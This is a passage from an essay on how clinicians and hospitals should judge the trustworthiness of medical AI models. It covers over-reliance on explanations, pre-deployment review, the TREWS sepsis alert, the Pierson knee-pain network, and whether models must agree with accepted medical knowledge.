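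Other findings are less reassuring about experts. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts had a lower opinion of AI advice than non-experts did but made similar numbers of errors when it was wrong. Among Khanna and colleagues' students, explanations most hurt the able ones who were appropriately unsure of their answers. Explanations raised these students' accuracy by 3.6 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when it was wrong, a slight net loss at GPT-4o's accuracy. Doubt is usually a good quality in a doctor, but it can also make a confident explanation more persuasive.

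Doctors in the skin disease experiments deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, so a system could make them commit to a diagnosis first. This is easy and probably worth doing, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Students in the study by Khanna and colleagues recorded their own answers before every piece of advice, and explanations of wrong advice still misled them.

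Time pressure probably makes all of this worse. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* notes that over-reliance often increases where patients are very ill and staff have a lot to think about. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study could take as long as they liked over each case. Even people with time to spare may not read what they are shown. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not always read the explanations in detail, contrary to what the study had assumed.

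Knowing more about AI does not seem to be enough for clinicians to use its advice well. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% of those who were not familiar with it at all. Two-thirds of the recommendations were right, so the most familiar clinicians were rejecting good advice. Clinicians with greater familiarity tended to make slightly worse choices and to be slightly more confident in them. Teaching clinicians to be suspicious of AI in general could easily have the same effect. They would need to learn where a particular model fails, and none of these experiments tested that kind of training.

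### Checking the model before anyone relies on it

Unlike a doctor at the bedside, a team that reviews a model before a hospital uses it can look at the whole model, compare many patients and spend an afternoon on a strange result. With the biased pneumonia model, reviewers could plot the predictions against age and see the jump at 80, whereas a clinician saw one X-ray with some colour over the bones.

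*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted death in intensive care from many variables in hospital records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. A doctor who saw this on one patient's chart might well accept it, because priests do visit the dying, but a reviewer would ask how the model would perform in a hospital with no chaplain or after visiting rules change.

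A correction made at this stage also protects every later patient. Suppose a fault would lead to 200 wrong decisions a year. Explanations at the bedside would prevent 40 of them if they stopped a fifth, roughly what the heatmaps achieved if their effect was real. A review with only a one-in-four chance of finding and fixing the fault would prevent 50 on average. But any single review would prevent either all 200 or none, so a hospital would still want someone to watch the model's results afterwards.

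Review is far from reliable. The German doctors disagreed about faulty graphs and invented explanations for odd curves. But a review team can remove a term from the model and measure the effect, while a doctor on shift can only accept or reject the model's advice.

A clinician can also examine the patient. Nearly all the participants in the Toronto interviews thought the model's prediction was broadly legitimate, but they decided to leave the baby's breathing tube in because they could still do more to prepare the baby to breathe without the tube. They trusted the bedside examination above any other source of information.

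Before switching on explanations, a hospital can test whether they help its staff tell right advice from wrong. It could show staff the model's predictions for past cases with known outcomes, including some wrong predictions, and add explanations to a random half of the cases. It could then compare how often staff accept right and wrong advice with and without explanations. The wrong predictions should include errors the model makes in practice, because staff who reject an absurd dose may still accept a plausible mistake.

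## Whether agreement with medical knowledge should be a condition of trust

Clinicians who want a model's features to fit evidence-based practice usually state the wish without arguing for it. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Clinicians have to answer for their decisions.
2. To answer for a decision, a clinician needs medical reasons for it.
3. A model that departs from accepted medical knowledge probably relies on patterns that will fail in other hospitals, or once staff act on its predictions.
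4. Clinicians can detect such departures.
5. Clinicians should therefore trust a model only if it agrees with accepted medical knowledge.

Most of the published debate is about the weaker demand that a model be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on it and found no consensus and no movement towards one over six years. A model can be perfectly explainable and still contradict accepted medical knowledge, as the additive pneumonia model did about asthma. Someone can therefore want explanations without demanding agreement with medical knowledge, though people who think doctors can do without explanations will usually reject both demands.

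### Who answers for the decision

Doctors are accountable for their decisions, and several papers in Blackman and Veerapen's review argue that this is unfair when they rely on a black-box model. If a patient sues, a doctor who followed an unexplained output can say only that it seemed reasonable, and the patient's lawyer will cite the injury as proof that it wasn't. A doctor whose diagnosis contradicts the model's may also have no rational way to settle the disagreement.

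Blackman and Veerapen reply that a court asks whether the doctor's conduct was reasonable, and that good decisions sometimes turn out badly. They compare a black box with a clinical guideline. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors weigh them against everything else they know and remain free to depart from them. The comparison is a fair argument that doctors can stay in charge of decisions when they use a black box. It's less convincing on whether they have good reasons to follow its output, because a guideline usually comes with information on how strong the evidence for a recommendation is, and a bare risk score doesn't.

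A doctor who ignores a correct AI warning because the features behind it look odd is also accountable for that decision. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy and reliability, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with those of the systems.

When a hospital is rationing care, patients may deserve reasons for a different purpose. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness in allocating medical resources requires explainability, because a fair process must let people see and challenge the reasons for a decision. That seems right for a patient refused an intensive care bed, but it supports openness rather than a requirement that models agree with medical knowledge. Age is an excellent predictor of death, so a model that relied on it would agree with medical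 knowledge, but a patient might still object to losing a bed because of their age.

### Reasons that do not depend on how a model works

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors can act responsibly without an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen treat him as the leading figure on his side of the debate. London argues that medicine knows too little about causes to hold models to such a standard. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades, although how it works remains uncertain. Theories have also badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and only a series of trials showed that they were wrong. London concludes that careful testing matters more than a plausible explanation of why something works.

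A doctor who prescribes lithium without knowing how it works is still relying on accepted medical knowledge, because that knowledge includes the results of trials. London's argument therefore refutes the claim that a model must rely on causes doctors understand, but not the more modest claim that it must fit what trials and studies of risk factors have found.

It does, however, point to a different kind of medical reason. A doctor could say, "In a trial on patients like you, fewer people died when doctors used this score." That reason is as respectable as the one for lithium, and because it concerns the model as a whole, nobody has to recognise each of the model's features first.

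Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this into a general account of trust. They call a process reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, and argue that a doctor may believe a result because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. They list four signs of reliability:

- developers have checked the system against known solutions and real data;
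- its results hold up when someone varies the model's assumptions;
- it has a record of success or failure in use;
- experts have judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation software can't provide this trust. A program that explains a black box is usually opaque itself, so the doctor needs a further reason to believe the explanation. This is a good argument against relying on SHAP charts or heatmaps alone. It doesn't apply to CURB-65 or an additive model, which a doctor can read directly.

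Durán and Jongsma don't really leave medical knowledge out either. Expert judgement is one of their four signs of reliability, and an expert judging a model will presumably ask whether its features make sense. They also propose adding transparency to the list, and at one point call it necessary for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that reliability doesn't require transparency.

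Doctors can accept a prediction and still disagree about how to act on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly identifies a premature baby as having an increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups are trying to keep the baby safe. To decide, they need reasons about treatment, harm and what the parents want, and a list of the model's features would provide few of these.

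London's critics think this requires too little of a model. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe two replies. Christian Herzog argues that trust needs justification, transparency and accountability as well as accuracy. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations that people can test and that are tied to hypotheses about causes. The second standard suits a model that recommends treatments but seems too high for one that only estimates risk, since even CURB-65 would be hard to reconcile with it. High urea predicts death from pneumonia, and doctors use it without first establishing that urea causes the deaths.

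A stronger reply to London is that researchers can test models much as they test drugs, but rarely do so as strictly. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, and only three looked at how the alerts affected real patients or their care. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it.

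A model's trial results may also generalize less well to new settings than a drug's. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that surpassed specialists during development but couldn't grade many images from a Thai hospital because of poor lighting. They answer that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she would with the people in a drug trial. That works for age or ethnicity, but hardly any doctor would think to compare the lighting. Only a local test would have caught the problem. A check of the model's features wouldn't have, because the network could have been using exactly the right blood vessels.

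### A sepsis alert with a record

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, is an example of trust based on a record of use. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports, from interviews with clinicians who worked with TREWS, that they could come to trust it without understanding machine learning deeply. Their own experience with the system, endorsement by experts, and the freedom to disagree with an alert all helped.

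Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. It caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, while alerts based on simpler criteria at other hospitals have been right less than 20% of the time. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS alerts. By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026).

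Patients may have benefited too. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) summarises a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis. When staff confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or about one fewer death for every 30 patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but the study did not randomise how quickly staff responded. Wards that answer alerts promptly may also give better care in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit. But staff probably respond fastest to the patients who look most ill, which could hide some of it.

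TREWS is weaker evidence against the demand for agreement than it seems. Its developers worked with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start. Because of clinicians' feedback, the version discussed in the interviews raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so each alert came with something a doctor would recognise as part of sepsis. Staff who learned from experience to trust TREWS were trusting a system whose alerts already made sense by their standards.

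Experience also doesn't reveal every problem with a system. Suppose a nurse has evaluated 50 alerts and 19 of them (38%) were right. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 51%, so she would notice a collapse in the system's performance but not a gradual decline. She would also learn little about the 18% of sepsis cases that TREWS missed, because they triggered no alert. She might never in her career see a fault that affects one patient in a thousand.

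### How strong a warning a departure is

The case for treating odd features as a warning relies heavily on examples like asthma in the pneumonia data. Little direct evidence supports the general claim that models which depart from medical knowledge tend to fail elsewhere. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model failed even though it used a medically sensible feature, antibiotics.

How much a hospital should worry when a model departs from medical knowledge depends partly on how complete that knowledge is. Suppose 100 models all predict well on past records, but 20 have a hidden fault that would harm patients, and 16 of those 20 visibly depart from medical knowledge. If medicine understands the disease only moderately well, many of the 80 sound models will depart from it too, perhaps 24. A model that departs then has a 40% chance of being faulty (16 out of 40), which is double the 20% rate among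 all the models, but it is still more likely to be sound. If medicine understands the disease so well that only four sound models depart from it, the chance of a fault rises to 80% (16 out of 20).

Knee pain belongs to the first kind of field. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses a model that Pierson and colleagues published in 2021 as its case study. The model is probably the best counterexample to the idea that departures from accepted medical knowledge are errors. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joints, by looking for standard signs on an X-ray. Black patients in the US report much more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. Many researchers had concluded that the extra pain came from outside the knee, from causes such as stress. The other possibility was that the grading system, which was based on decades-old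 work on white British populations, missed something inside the knee.

Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported rather than the grade radiologists assigned. They tested it on 1,295 other patients.

| Adjusted for | Extra pain among Black patients (points) | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 | – |
| The radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
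| The network's score | 6.1 | 43% |

The network had evidently detected signs of pain in the images that the grade leaves out. If its developers had required it to agree with the grade, it would not have learned to use those signs. This matters for treatment because patients with worse grades are more likely to be offered a knee replacement. Using the network's score in place of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%.

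The test patients came from the same research programme as the training patients, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere, and Pierson and colleagues say the model needs testing in other populations. The model explains only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and nobody knows which features of the knee it uses. The study shows that a model can depart from accepted knowledge because that knowledge is incomplete, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital should use this model.

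Other accepted formulas have been worse than incomplete. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites the race-correction terms long used in calculations of kidney function, lung function and risk in childbirth. These terms often disadvantaged Black patients, and several specialties are now re-examining them. A model required to agree with the formulas of the time would have copied the error, and a reviewer comparing the two would have counted the agreement in the model's favor.

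### Disagreements to investigate and disagreements to reject

Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, note that people can use a readable model to check that its reasoning fits medical knowledge or to learn something new. But a fault in the model and a discovery can look the same at first. For example, asthma lowering the risk of death and a knee with apparently mild damage causing severe pain are both surprising. Four considerations help distinguish faults from discoveries.

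One consideration is whether someone can explain where a pattern came from and whether it would persist once the model was in use. The pneumonia project's doctors had a convincing explanation for the asthma pattern, and it implied that the pattern would vanish if hospitals sent patients with asthma home. That is enough to reject the asthma term for admission decisions. London argues that hospitals should use each model only for the decisions for which someone has tested it. This is an excellent rule for hospitals, but the researchers realised that the records couldn't support admission decisions only after noticing that the asthma pattern looked wrong. Without some comparison with medical knowledge, they might not have known that they needed London's rule.

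The strength of the evidence behind the contradicted knowledge also matters. Large trials and settled physiology deserve more deference than a grading system developed in one population and applied to another. A model that treated dangerously high potassium as harmless would contradict extensive evidence, while the knee model departed from a scale whose link with pain was already in dispute.

Investigators can also test rival explanations for a network's accuracy. Pierson and colleagues checked whether their network was only inferring each patient's race from the X-ray and using that to predict pain. They ruled this out because the network still predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race. They also found no sign that it relied on image artefacts or on something specific to one recruitment site. When they retrained it without any Black patients, it accounted for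 much less of the racial gap than networks trained on equally large but diverse groups. Each of these tests could have exposed a shortcut, though none revealed which features of the X-ray the network uses.

Finally, a hospital should consider what happens if it guesses wrong. If it used the knee model to decide who gets a second assessment, a mistake would send some patients to an unnecessary appointment, whereas a mistake could kill someone if it used the pneumonia model to decide who goes home. The hospital could therefore use the knee model while still investigating an unexplained feature, but not the pneumonia model.

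### Who can spot a departure

The claim that clinicians can detect a model's departures from medical knowledge is the weakest of the four premises, at least for a clinician looking at one patient's prediction. Experiments with wrong advice give little reason to think that explanations reliably protect her. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health, thinks explanations may do harm. In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she argued that people find explained AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. She would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs. She thinks explanations are useful mainly to people who audit a model for flaws and bias.

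Rudin (2018) also distrusts after-the-fact explanations, but argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models people can read instead of explaining black boxes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, and doubts that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box.

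Blackman and Veerapen object that readability must have a price. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can at most equal the best model of any kind. In symbols, if R is the set of readable models and A the set of all models, then

max accuracy over R ≤ max accuracy over A

This is true, but a hospital gets the model that developers managed to train on limited data, not the best possible one, and a smaller set of candidates can make a good model easier to find. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, the additive model did slightly better than random forests and boosted trees. Bektaş and Gönen describe a similar result with a model that predicts tumour size from gene activity. The model grouped genes by biological pathway, was at least as accurate as alternatives such as random forests, and used far fewer features.

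Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images. The knee network was valuable because it used something that radiologists had no name for, so a model restricted to their named findings would probably have missed it. Researchers may eventually identify what the network used and build a readable model around it, but they would still have needed the black box to learn that it existed.

In her talk, Ghassemi also cited a study in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula. The participants were estimating apartment prices and judging one prediction at a time, whereas someone reviewing a medical model before a hospital adopts it would judge the whole model. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that readable models make people more vigilant.

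A team that can inspect and test the whole model will detect some departures from accepted medical knowledge, but a doctor on a night shift mostly won't. If agreement with that knowledge is to be a condition of trust, the hospital or the developer has to apply it before the doctor receives the model.

### What the law asks clinicians to be able to review

US law already gives developers a reason to let clinicians see the basis of a recommendation. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets several conditions. Among other things, it must let the professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software, and it must not analyse medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this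 exemption in January 2026, but the statute itself sets the review condition.

A black-box network that reads X-rays can't use the exemption, but its maker can still seek the FDA's permission to sell it as a device by providing evidence that it is safe and effective. The statute doesn't require the basis of a recommendation to agree with accepted medical knowledge, and leaves clinicians to judge whether it does.

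The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment. Developers must make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override it. These rules don't yet apply to medical devices. The act set August 2027 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year.

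Some lawyers find a broader right to an explanation in the EU's data protection law. Blackman and Veerapen note that, according to critics, the crucial wording is in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. They conclude that European fundamental rights rule out black boxes that make clinical decisions on their own, but not those that a clinician consults along with other evidence.

Babic and Cohen (2024), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that explainability would have to meet certain standards before it could be a moral requirement, let alone a legal one, and that current methods often fail to meet them. They think lawmakers should hesitate before going further in requiring it. There is more reason for caution about requiring agreement with medical knowledge. Such a law would have to specify whose knowledge counts and on what date, and it could have banned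 a kidney calculator for leaving out a race correction.

### Three versions of the condition

A hospital could make agreement a strict condition and refuse any model that departs from accepted medical knowledge. It could treat agreement as a rebuttable presumption and keep a departing model out of use until someone shows that the departure is real and will hold in the planned use. Or it could require only proven performance and ignore which features the model uses.

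The 100 imaginary models illustrate the drawbacks of each choice. All of them predict well on past records, but 20 are faulty and the other 80 are sound. Sixteen of the faulty models and 24 of the sound ones depart from medical knowledge. Suppose investigators examine those 40 models, rejecting 12 of the 16 faulty ones and clearing 20 of the 24 sound ones.

| Condition | Sound models in use, out of 80 | Faulty models in use, out of 20 | Investigations |
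|---|---|---|---|
| Strict agreement | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 76 | 8 | 40 |
| Performance on past records only | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Replacing the strict condition with the presumption admits 20 more sound models and four more faulty ones. This is worthwhile unless a faulty model does more than five times as much harm as a sound one does good. Replacing the presumption with no condition admits only four more sound models and 12 more faulty ones, which is worthwhile only if a faulty model does less than a third as much harm as a sound one does good. These figures depend on the investigators' skill. If they found an excuse for every departure, the presumption would admit as many faulty models as having no condition.

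Requiring strict agreement would also exclude much of what makes models useful. In the hospital infection data, a model limited to known risk factors was barely better than chance. The requirement would make trust depend on events unrelated to the model, too. If a guideline committee changed its mind about a risk factor, a model that had worked well for years would no longer count as trustworthy.

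London would object that by proof he means evidence about the particular decision the model will inform, ideally from a trial that measures patient outcomes, and not performance on past records. A good trial would catch many of the 20 faulty models, but only by exposing patients to them. No ethics committee should approve a trial that sends asthma patients home because a model predicts they are safe. Drug companies have the same problem, so they test compounds in the laboratory before giving them to people. Those tests are often wrong about what will happen in humans, as a comparison with medical knowledge is often wrong about models. Both are still worth doing first because they are cheap and harm no one.

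If patients did better with a model in trials at several hospitals like the one considering it, an odd feature in the model would be a poor reason to refuse it. The feature might still be a reason to look more closely at certain patients. A fault that affects one patient in 500 would affect about ten people in a trial of 5,000, too few to change the overall result, but a reviewer who had seen the odd feature would know which patients to check.

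The presumption seems the most defensible of the three, provided its strength depends on how the model is used. A model that helps managers plan next week's beds could keep almost any feature that predicts well, but one used to decide which patients go home should need strong evidence for every important departure from accepted medical knowledge. The developer should supply that evidence, since it has the data and stands to profit.

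The presumption is harder to apply to a network that nobody can interpret, because a hospital can't tell whether it departs from medical knowledge. Assuming that it doesn't would reward developers for opacity. It would be safer to assume that it does, and to ask for tests like those Pierson and colleagues ran, followed by a trial in other hospitals. By that standard, the knee model would be promising but not ready for deciding who gets surgery.
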